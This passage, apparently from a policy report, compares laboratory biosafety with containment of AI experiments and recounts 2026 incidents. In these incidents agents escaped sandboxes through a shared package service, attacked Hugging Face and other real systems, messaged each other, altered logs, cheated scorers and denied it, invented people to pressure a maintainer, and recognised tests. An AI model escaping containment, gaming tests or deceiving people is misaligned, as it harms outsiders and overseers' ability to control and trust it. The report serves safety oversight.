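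That complaint is fair, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that better laboratories deserve some credit. But 33 billion years is not believable for anything people run. Suppose that once in a million years someone mislabels a vial and sends live virus to an unprepared laboratory, where it infects a worker. Even with a 5% chance of spread, that mistake would add more than 1,000 times the total risk Fouchier calculated.

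The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later assessed the risk in more detail and also found it far higher than Fouchier had. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites Gryphon's estimate that accidents in all US research of this kind have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Even dividing the lowest figure equally among 100 laboratories gives each a risk thousands of times higher than Fouchier calculated.

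### OpenAI's models break out

In the AI incidents of 2026, models broke through a barrier, testers set one up wrongly, or testers left one open because they had underestimated the risk. Nearly all the incidents happened during hacking tests like the third test case, the cyber test with safeguards off.

The most serious known breakout happened in July. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 challenges in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service was connected to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to get online and to leave messages for each other.

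OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data and login credentials. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some private test data from Hugging Face ended up in a public dataset. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

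METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately. They identified 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The agents were mainly trying to pass the test. They had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the challenges, but they expected the scoring program to catch this, so they attacked Hugging Face to find out how the program worked. OpenAI's version didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. A capable model with a hard task and a lot of time can therefore cause a containment failure on this scale without scheming.

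OpenAI also missed several chances to stop it. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and getting online without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't realise this was happening. They closed the known holes, rebuilt the package service and restarted the tests. By July 8, the agents had found new ways out.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to check whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. It then strengthened its isolation and started monitoring this kind of test.

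These changes didn't prevent another break-out on September 20, Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). This time an agent was training on search tasks with a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) explains that the agent found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet.

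The known consequences were much smaller than in July, but a second barrier also failed. This was the incident in which work continued for about two and a half hours after the alarm. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown, which should have ended the run, didn't work.

By OpenAI's own account, quoted by IANS, its safety case for this training rested on two assumptions: the model had no way to reach the live internet, and monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the attempt. But a safety case also has to show that detection leads to a shutdown, and this one apparently relied on a shutdown that failed. The company paused work with its most capable models while it fixed the gap and tested the system further.

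### Anthropic's models attack real targets

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models were meant to attack simulated targets on a closed network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, although their instructions described their environment as a simulation. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

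The models didn't have to break anything to leave containment. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

The instructions may have made the mistake more dangerous. Telling a model that every target is fake gives it a reason to dismiss signs that one is real. That is fine while the network is closed, but it removes a safeguard if the network turns out to be open.

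SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* adds that Meta had similar incidents, and that all of Anthropic's and Meta's incidents were connected to tests run by the same security firm, Irregular. The firm has since begun publishing detailed reports on what went wrong. Outsourcing tests probably makes sense for a developer that lacks the expertise, but when several developers use the same firm, one mistake by that firm can affect them all.

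A wrong network setting is the AI failure most like an ordinary laboratory accident, because it is a procedural error. Blacksell and colleagues found that procedural errors caused more infections than all other causes combined. Better sandboxing software wouldn't necessarily help. Someone has to check before each test that the network is closed, preferably by trying to reach the outside from inside it.

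### The UK institute leaves the internet open

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them 122 times in total. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

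AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. It also stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. The sandbox successfully protected AISI's own systems, but there was no comparable protection for everyone else.

A decision about whether open internet access was still safe should have protected them. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. The testers also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models with alignment training hadn't clearly needed that instruction.

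The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on July 28. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Since then, AISI has been adding network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. Testers will have to justify internet access each time. AISI is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, which is sensible because nobody was watching for it at the time.

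Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem unsolvable without going beyond the test. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where 93% of the challenges that agents discussed in their messages came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks that seem impossible therefore look like a hazard in themselves. But some of AISI's agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

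Testing can also miss a problem that appears only in longer use. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long-running work when monitoring revealed behaviour that its earlier tests hadn't caught. It later restored limited access under monitoring (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*).

### What small risks add up to

No AI developer has published a failure rate comparable to infections per laboratory-year. Calculating one would require knowing how many similar tests ended without trouble. AISI's figures come closest. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. These figures measure how often a model uses an opening that testers have left, and are weak evidence of how often a closed barrier fails.

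Even a very low failure rate becomes a problem when a laboratory repeats an experiment many times. If each run has a 0.1% chance of a containment failure, the chance that 1,000 independent runs all avoid one is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one failure. To keep the total risk across those runs below 1%, the laboratory would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per run.

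*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* notes that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each had the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, their work over ten years would carry a 1.4% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic, even though each laboratory could truthfully describe its own yearly risk as small.

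AI developers reach large numbers much faster than biology laboratories do. A laboratory takes a year to accumulate one laboratory-year, whereas OpenAI's July incident alone involved 1,200 agents exchanging messages.

It is also hard to show that a failure rate is low enough. In their reply to Fouchier, Lipsitch and Inglesby used the standard statistical rule that if nothing has gone wrong in a given number of trials, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by that number. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a laboratory can be reasonably confident only that its failure rate is below 0.3%. To support a claim of one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 such runs, all with a comparable model under comparable conditions.

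### Barriers that fail together

Laboratories use several barriers so that one can hold when another fails. If three barriers each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a million runs. Fouchier's estimate is so low because he multiplied the probabilities for his safeguards in this way.

But barriers often share a weakness. Suppose a single fault defeats all three barriers in one run out of 1,000. The total risk is then about one in 1,000, not one in a million, and strengthening each barrier hardly helps unless someone fixes the shared fault.

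Several of Fouchier's safeguards, including antiviral drugs and quarantine, depend on the laboratory noticing that a worker was exposed. Suppose it misses one infection in ten. Quarantine then reduces the chance of spread about ninefold, even if it works as well as Fouchier assumed whenever the laboratory uses it. Adding more measures that depend on noticing the infection could never bring the total reduction above tenfold.

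Even the estimate of one in ten may be optimistic. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote a review of biosafety research which found that investigators couldn't identify a direct cause for most laboratory-acquired infections. This suggests that staff often didn't notice anything going wrong.

AI containment has the same problem wherever barriers depend on detection. A fast halt order, a team on call and a rule for pausing suspicious work all rely on the monitor raising an alarm. They would have done little in July, when nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning.

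OpenAI's sandboxes may have been well isolated in other respects, but they all connected to the same package service, and a flaw in it let agents escape from many of them. The agents then told each other what they had found. In AISI's test, too, one agent left instructions and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

The runs in both incidents were therefore not independent, which changes what the 63% figure means. If failures tend to happen together, a laboratory with the same average failure rate may go longer without a failure and then have hundreds at once, so a long quiet period is weaker evidence of safety. It also makes sense to prevent agents in separate runs from communicating, even when each agent seems harmless alone.

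Barriers that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. For example, deleting dangerous knowledge from a model has little in common with cutting its network connection, whereas two monitors built from the same model could easily miss the same problems.

### How an AI model differs from a microbe

Unlike microbes, which escape when people or equipment let them out, AI agents can look for a way out themselves. OpenAI's agents did so again within days of the company repairing the first way out. A random fault in a network might go unused for years if nothing inside looks for it. When a capable model is searching, the chance of failure depends less on how rare faults are and more on whether any exist.

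AI models also improve every year, so a sandbox that has held every model so far may not hold the next one. AISI's incident shows how quickly a reasonable judgement can go out of date. Data on tuberculosis from a decade ago are still useful because the bacterium hasn't become better at escaping, but AI laboratories should probably give much more weight to tests of their containment with the current model than to a long record with older ones.

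Copying a model makes containment failures larger. Each copy can try a different route out, and one that succeeds can send its method to the others. Microbes also multiply, but they can't pass on information about the building's layout.

In other respects, AI models are easier to stop and investigate than pathogens. AISI could end every run within an hour, while nobody can recall a virus from an infected town. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts of the July agents' work, including their reasoning, so the investigators could see why many agents joined the attack. Biologists investigating an infection rarely get such detailed records.

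These advantages depend on the laboratory using them. OpenAI had relevant evidence in May and didn't act on it in time. The July agents also worked on altering records of their own actions, according to Forlini, so logs need to be stored where a model can't reach them.

### Whether perfect containment is possible

People sometimes cite a mathematical result as proof that containing a very capable AI is hopeless. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) considered an AI that could run any possible program. They argued that containing it perfectly would require a procedure that could always tell in advance whether a program would harm people, and they proved that no such procedure exists.

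The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If someone had a perfect harm checker, they could take any harmless program and add a harmful instruction at the end. The new program would cause harm only if the original one stopped, so they could use the checker to find out whether any harmless program stops, which Turing's result rules out.

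The proof is correct, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It applies only to a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program. A laboratory can instead use a cautious checker that approves only programs it can show to be safe. This checker would reject many harmless programs, which would hinder research but would not be a containment failure.

Real experiments also have limited time and memory. A laboratory can make sure that a program stops by a set time by switching off the computer, even though no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop on its own. A cap on computing power works the same way. An air gap also limits what a program can reach, without anyone having to predict what the program will do.

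A superintelligence might still find a way around these limits, for example by persuading someone to connect a cable. That would be a failure of people or engineering, and the theorem gives no estimate of how likely it is. The failures of 2026 were also of this kind. They came from a vulnerable shared service, a gap in a filter, a wrong setting and an outdated judgement about risk, all of which the laboratories could have fixed.

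## What containment costs the experiment

A sealed network would have prevented AISI's July incident, but it might also have made the models seem less dangerous than they were.

The main trade-off in contained research is that a barrier can remove both the hazard and the thing researchers want to measure. How much they lose depends on the question. An air gap has almost no effect on a study of whether further training removes a harmless secret from a small model, but it interferes much more with a study of how well a model can attack companies over the internet.

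### Models that recognise a test

A sandbox full of fictional companies doesn't look much like ordinary work, and a model may notice. It might then behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Either way, the test no longer shows what the model would do outside the sandbox.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the user seemed to have an actual problem to solve.

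Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-weight families. Needham and colleagues had tested nine models on the same scale in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents working with tools, which is how the cyber test works.

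Small differences between these scores don't mean much. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in the ratings of real use came from which model wrote the transcript. Every model they tested rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use.

The models were also answering a direct question, which is easier than noticing a test unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat the models' scores as an upper bound, if the models answer honestly. They didn't test that assumption, and it is least safe for the large scheming model, which would have a reason to hide that it recognized a test.

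Some models notice unprompted that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its scheming runs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that the model often worked out the test's precise purpose. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of remarks is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

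Containment can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, even though AISI had taken some countermeasures beforehand.

Containment is probably not the main reason models recognise tests. On a selection of ordinary benchmarks, three leading models answered "test" more than 83% of the time on average. Many tests would be easy to recognise even if researchers ran them on an open network.

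### When the model is right that nobody gets hurt

After its models attacked real systems, Anthropic built a simulation of the situation. It gave the models access to a simulated internet and a hacking task they could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, 82% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so 31% and 33% of the time.

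These figures are hard to interpret. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it thought that the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors. The newer models also did harm only after correctly concluding that the environment was fake. The test therefore can't distinguish a reckless model from one that saw that it had no victims. Anthropic also says that the AI running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

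A simulated internet restores the model's opportunity to attempt harm, so researchers can see what it tries, but it doesn't restore real consequences. More convincing simulations would help. Anthropic suspects that the AI-written messages from its simulated people sometimes revealed the simulation because they sounded AI-written.

Replaying real events is a better option when a record exists. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at chosen points in the transcript of its actual attack and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed the model's actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is much stronger evidence of recklessness than the 82% figure. Replays need no live connection, but the best transcripts for them come from containment failures.

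Researchers who have the weights can also try to change the model's internal representation of being tested. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. It could restore some of what a sealed setting removes, but researchers would have to check that they had changed the model's belief about the test and not its behaviour more generally.

### What a cap on computing power hides

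Limiting how long a model can work makes it look weaker. AISI raised the limits in its own tests in mid-2026. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that the model solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking challenges only once it could use at least 10 million tokens, and that some took up to 50 million.

AISI also estimates a model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from roughly two hours to 14. A laboratory that tested only with the smaller budget would have underestimated its model's horizon by a factor of about seven.

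This happens because longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and can use billions on one that takes a week. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. No model could break into "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

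*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with budgets from 5 million to 100 million tokens. On the hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so a laboratory that keeps the same cap from year to year will increasingly underestimate its models.

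Caps on computing power don't always matter, though. On a set of difficult medical questions, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Extra computing power seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

The simplest remedy is to test at several budgets and plot the results. METR (2026) explains that a raw score is fine if it hardly changes with spending, but otherwise the measure must account for spending. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound on the system's ability. The curve can't show how much better the system would do with a larger budget, though AISI is working on ways to forecast this from cheaper runs.

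A laboratory can also cap the number of agents that run at once rather than how long each one works, which prevents the kind of mass break-out OpenAI had in July. But a budget large enough to show what a model can do also gives it time to stray from its task. The runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which is a good reason to pair a large budget with live monitoring.

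Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI examined cheated on hacking tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Containment can prevent some cheating, because a model without internet access can't look up a published solution.

### How far findings from model organisms carry over

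Containment is cheapest for small models with artificial faults, but developers mostly want to know about large models with faults that nobody put there. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes four degrees of realism between these extremes:

1. The model can show the bad behaviour if researchers explicitly train or prompt it to.
2. The behaviour appears without direct instruction, in a training set-up that makes it unusually likely.
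3. The behaviour appears in training much like what developers normally use.
4. The behaviour appears even though the training was designed to prevent it.

The first degree shows that a behaviour is possible. If researchers train a model to behave well until its release and then turn on its users, they learn almost nothing about how likely this is to happen by accident. The second degree identifies a possible cause. The third suggests that ordinary developers may already be producing the behaviour, and the fourth suggests that their remedies don't work. For instance, a model penalised for cheating might learn to cheat only when it won't get caught.

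The proposal uses the amount of artificial steering needed to produce a failure as a rough measure of how far away that failure is. If a model deceives its trainers only when given a written instruction to deceive them, the danger is probably further off than if it deceives them after normal training.

In an example at the second degree, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged reward hacking, or getting a high score in ways the developers didn't intend. In a simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The simulation's software flaws were deliberately easy to exploit, so the test measured willingness rather than skill.

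The result supports the idea that rewarding cheating can lead to this kind of attack. It doesn't show that reward hacking caused the real attack, which involved different models from a different company. The experiment is still a good template for contained research, because using easy targets to study a model's willingness to attack requires much less dangerous hacking ability.

Containment isn't the only reason findings fail to transfer, since they can fail to carry over even between ordinary models from the same developer. When Anthropic gave its models tasks they couldn't complete without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

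Researchers can partly address this by repeating the experiment on models of several sizes to see whether the effect grows, shrinks or stays the same, which gives them some basis for predicting what a larger model would do. The prediction could still fail if an effect appears suddenly, as consistent emergent misalignment from training on insecure code did in Schreiber and Goldstein's largest models. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so even a clear average trend may not hold for a particular ability.

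Researchers can also reduce the artificial steering step by step, as the proposal recommends. But reaching the third or fourth degree doesn't always require building a dangerous model on purpose, because large models trained in normal ways sometimes turn out badly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to explaining away evidence that its actions were harmful, and that leaving out some training meant to teach the model proper limits had probably contributed. Studying such a model is highly realistic, but nobody knows in advance what is wrong with it, which is why researchers wanted model organisms.

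### Results that outsiders can't check

If only a few vetted employees can use a model and its weights never leave the site, other scientists can't repeat the experiment. Replication matters more than usual here because the company running the experiment often has a financial interest in the result.

Open weights allow much closer scrutiny. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that a simple classifier using their internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with a score above 0.7 in every model. The study also followed one model family through successive stages of training. Li and colleagues consider such methods an important complement to asking models questions, but note that outside researchers can't use them on the leading closed models. Developers can, so the best evidence about the strongest models tends to stay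 inside their companies.

Anthropic's reports on its own incidents show why outside checks are valuable. In July 2026 it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had been misaligned and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but for more than a month the public had seen only the milder interpretation.

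Giving vetted outsiders access can restore some of the scrutiny that secrecy removes. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with its investigators, for an initial eight weeks. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic soon found some that its first search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. It also published the full transcript of Mythos 5's attack so that anyone could analyse it.

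This lets outsiders review the same evidence, but replication would require a second team to run the experiment again, perhaps inside the same secure site. A laboratory could also publish a harmless version on a small model, so that other researchers could at least check that the method works. Neither option prevents knowledge from concentrating among the people the developer lets in.

### The cyber test at two containment levels

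Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network without human help. The developer tests the model on "The Last Ones", which AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The testers remove the model's refusals and allow it 100 million tokens per run.

At level 2 of the illustrative ladder, the model can still reach a few approved sites, such as one for downloading software. At level 3 it is offline, so the testers have to supply stored web pages, a local library of hacking tools and simulated internet services.

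| What the developer wants to know | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model complete the attack? | Yes, if it succeeds without looking up the solution | Yes, if it succeeds |
| Does a failure mean that it lacks the skill? | Fairly good evidence if the curve has levelled off | Weaker evidence, because it may have lacked a tool |
| Would it go after outsiders? | Blocked attempts to reach real systems are informative | Attacks on simulated outsiders are harder to interpret |
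| Could it beat an actively defended network? | Not from this test | Not from this test |

If the model can break in at level 3, with only stored pages and a fixed set of tools, an attacker who gives it the live internet can probably do at least as well. The developer therefore doesn't need to repeat the test with looser containment.

Failure at level 3 is ambiguous, but testers can narrow down the cause by checking what the model tried to download, adding the missing tools and running the test again. If the model still fails and more tokens no longer help, a missing skill becomes the more likely explanation. A level 2 test would then add information about live access and, unless the model was deliberately underperforming, would be less dangerous than it first seemed.

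Neither version shows how the model would do against defenders who are watching for it. That gap comes from the design of the target, so a laboratory can close it without loosening containment. AISI plans to build simulated networks with active monitoring and responses to an attack like those real staff would make.

AISI's arrangement now falls between the two levels. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work after adding the promised network controls and monitoring and changing how it designs tests. The improvements took about two months, while developers continued to release new models.

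## Who sets the level and who can stop the work

AISI decided for itself when to pause and restart its hacking tests, and AI companies do the same with their own experiments. In the United States, microbiologists working with dangerous agents usually need someone else's agreement.

### How biology divides the authority

Under the *NIH Guidelines*, the scientist leading a recombinant DNA project proposes a containment level. The institution's biosafety committee reviews the proposal and can set a different level. The committee needs at least five members, and at least two must have no other connection to the institution so that they can speak for the surrounding community. Members can't take part in approving their own projects.

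The amount of review depends on the experiment. Researchers who want to put new genes into a dangerous pathogen generally have to wait for approval. Many lower-risk experiments can start as soon as the researcher notifies the committee, and some are exempt. A few experiments also need approval from NIH.

A second body, the Federal Select Agent Program, controls the most dangerous agents. CDC and the US Department of Agriculture run it jointly, and a laboratory must register with it before holding a select agent. The program can inspect a laboratory without warning and suspend its registration immediately. Laboratories also need its approval before doing certain experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.

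The program has used this power against the government's own laboratories. In 2019 its inspectors found failures at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, including problems with the system for decontaminating waste water. CDC suspended the institute's registration that July, and the Army couldn't restart the work until CDC let some of it resume in November.

### How well committees and inspections work

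In 2004 a watchdog group called the Sunshine Project asked hundreds of biosafety committees for their minutes and found that some had never met and others approved projects with hardly any discussion. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the minutes online, which makes inactive committees easier to spot.

Inspectors depend heavily on what laboratories tell them. A worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in 2006, but the university didn't report the infection until 2007, after an outside group, the Sunshine Project, had requested its records. CDC then suspended the university's select agent work, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

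Inspections can also miss a fault that nobody knows about. Over 12 years, the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah shipped live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories, believing it had killed the bacteria with radiation. The mistake was discovered in 2015, when a recipient grew the bacteria.

In 2017, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the program wasn't fully independent, because CDC and the Department of Agriculture run some of the laboratories it oversees. The two agencies had reduced this conflict of interest by leading inspections of each other's laboratories. The office also found that the program hadn't formally worked out which activities were riskiest, so its inspections might not focus on them.

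Some work also falls outside the rules. A company that takes no NIH money can ignore the *NIH Guidelines*. The select agent rules apply to everyone, but they cover only the agents on the list.

This evidence doesn't measure how committees affect accidents, because nobody has run comparable laboratories with and without one. The cases suggest that outside authority works best once a problem is known and is much less reliable at finding one.

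### OpenAI pauses its own work

AI developers propose and approve their own safeguards, and they decide when to stop the work. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are examples.

After the July break-out, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the paused jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. On August 18 it disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, citing the break-out and early evidence that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking.

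OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence about the model's behaviour. Many other jobs involving Astra also had to wait until they met the new security standard, with safety research first in the queue. OpenAI says the changes caused great cost and delay.

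It also admits that it graded its own work badly. Before July, its monitoring concentrated on models in use inside the company and on major training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. It didn't monitor every test in which a model had tools, and the break-out happened in one of those tests. A committee might have made the same mistake, but an outside member could at least have asked why a hacking test ranked below ordinary internal use.

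Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the August pause by arguing that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Three weeks later, Anthropic concluded that its models had been misaligned when they attacked real systems. The company may have been sincere in August, but its assurance could not replace an inspection.

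The second pause followed the break-out of September 20. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS reports that OpenAI would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing further tests in which it attacked its own system.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported OpenAI's announcement of the restart on October 23, about three weeks later.

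OpenAI had test evidence to support the restart. It had kept a few outside connections for measurement, logging and checking users' identities, and its testing agents got limited internet access through nearly all of them. OpenAI installed patches, tightened the network limits and told the suppliers. But according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), frontier training will stay disconnected from the internet until OpenAI itself thinks its safeguards are good enough.

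OpenAI therefore chose the conditions, ran the tests and judged the results. METR and Redwood Research were also examining its systems, and Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports that they announced several new vulnerabilities on October 22. By then, training had been running for three weeks. No law gave outside investigators or anyone else a veto over the restart.

### Safety cases need someone to reject them

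A safety case could give outsiders something more definite to check. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define it as an argument about the safety of a system used in a particular context. They think it could be useful both for companies regulating themselves and for governments.

The safety case for a hazardous experiment depends more on the context than on the system. Researchers would have to argue that running a model trained to scheme is acceptably safe in a particular building, on a particular network, for a stated period, because nobody could honestly argue that the model itself is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the traditional safety case as an argument that a system is safe to deploy, which doesn't quite fit a model that nobody will ever deploy.

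OpenAI's approach comes closer because it applies to training, which would include many attempts to build a large model organism. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI suggests that the documentation cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, and says it is working on a framework to codify these practices.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. Requiring the argument only when a model moves to wider use would be easier for a developer, but it would miss most hazardous experiments, because they begin and end in the research stage.

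Writing down a safety argument doesn't guarantee that anyone tests it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, partly because the people writing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. OpenAI's safety case before the September break-out had a similar weakness, because it relied on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the internet.

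In Britain's nuclear industry, an outside regulator reviews the operator's safety case and can refuse permission to go ahead. A developer that reviews its own safety case may still catch mistakes by writing it, but it has an obvious reason to accept a weak argument when rejecting it would delay a costly experiment.

### Reviewers the company chooses

Anthropic provides for somewhat more outside review. The 2025 version of its policy left the main decisions about safeguards to the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3 added outside review of the company's Risk Reports in some circumstances. The reviewers must have no major conflict of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment.

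That could embarrass the company into changing course. But Anthropic appoints the reviewers, they have no power to stop anything, and the reports may not cover short-lived model organisms. METR's temporary access to Anthropic's transcripts was similarly limited because it came after the incidents.

More companies will soon have auditors. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). On December 3, they agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

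The companies have until December 31 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and until the end of January to write standards for internal controls and create independent committees to check their compliance with the accord. These committees somewhat resemble biosafety committees, but they would review a company's overall compliance, and the accord doesn't ask them to approve individual experiments. The companies haven't fully defined which "critical areas" the new controls should monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). If those areas don't include hazardous experiments, the auditors may never review any.

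### What the laws reach

Laws on advanced AI mostly grew out of concern about released models, though some also reach what happens inside a company.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including a model getting around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these risks. A summary could mention a hazardous experiment, but the developer doesn't need the state's approval to run it.

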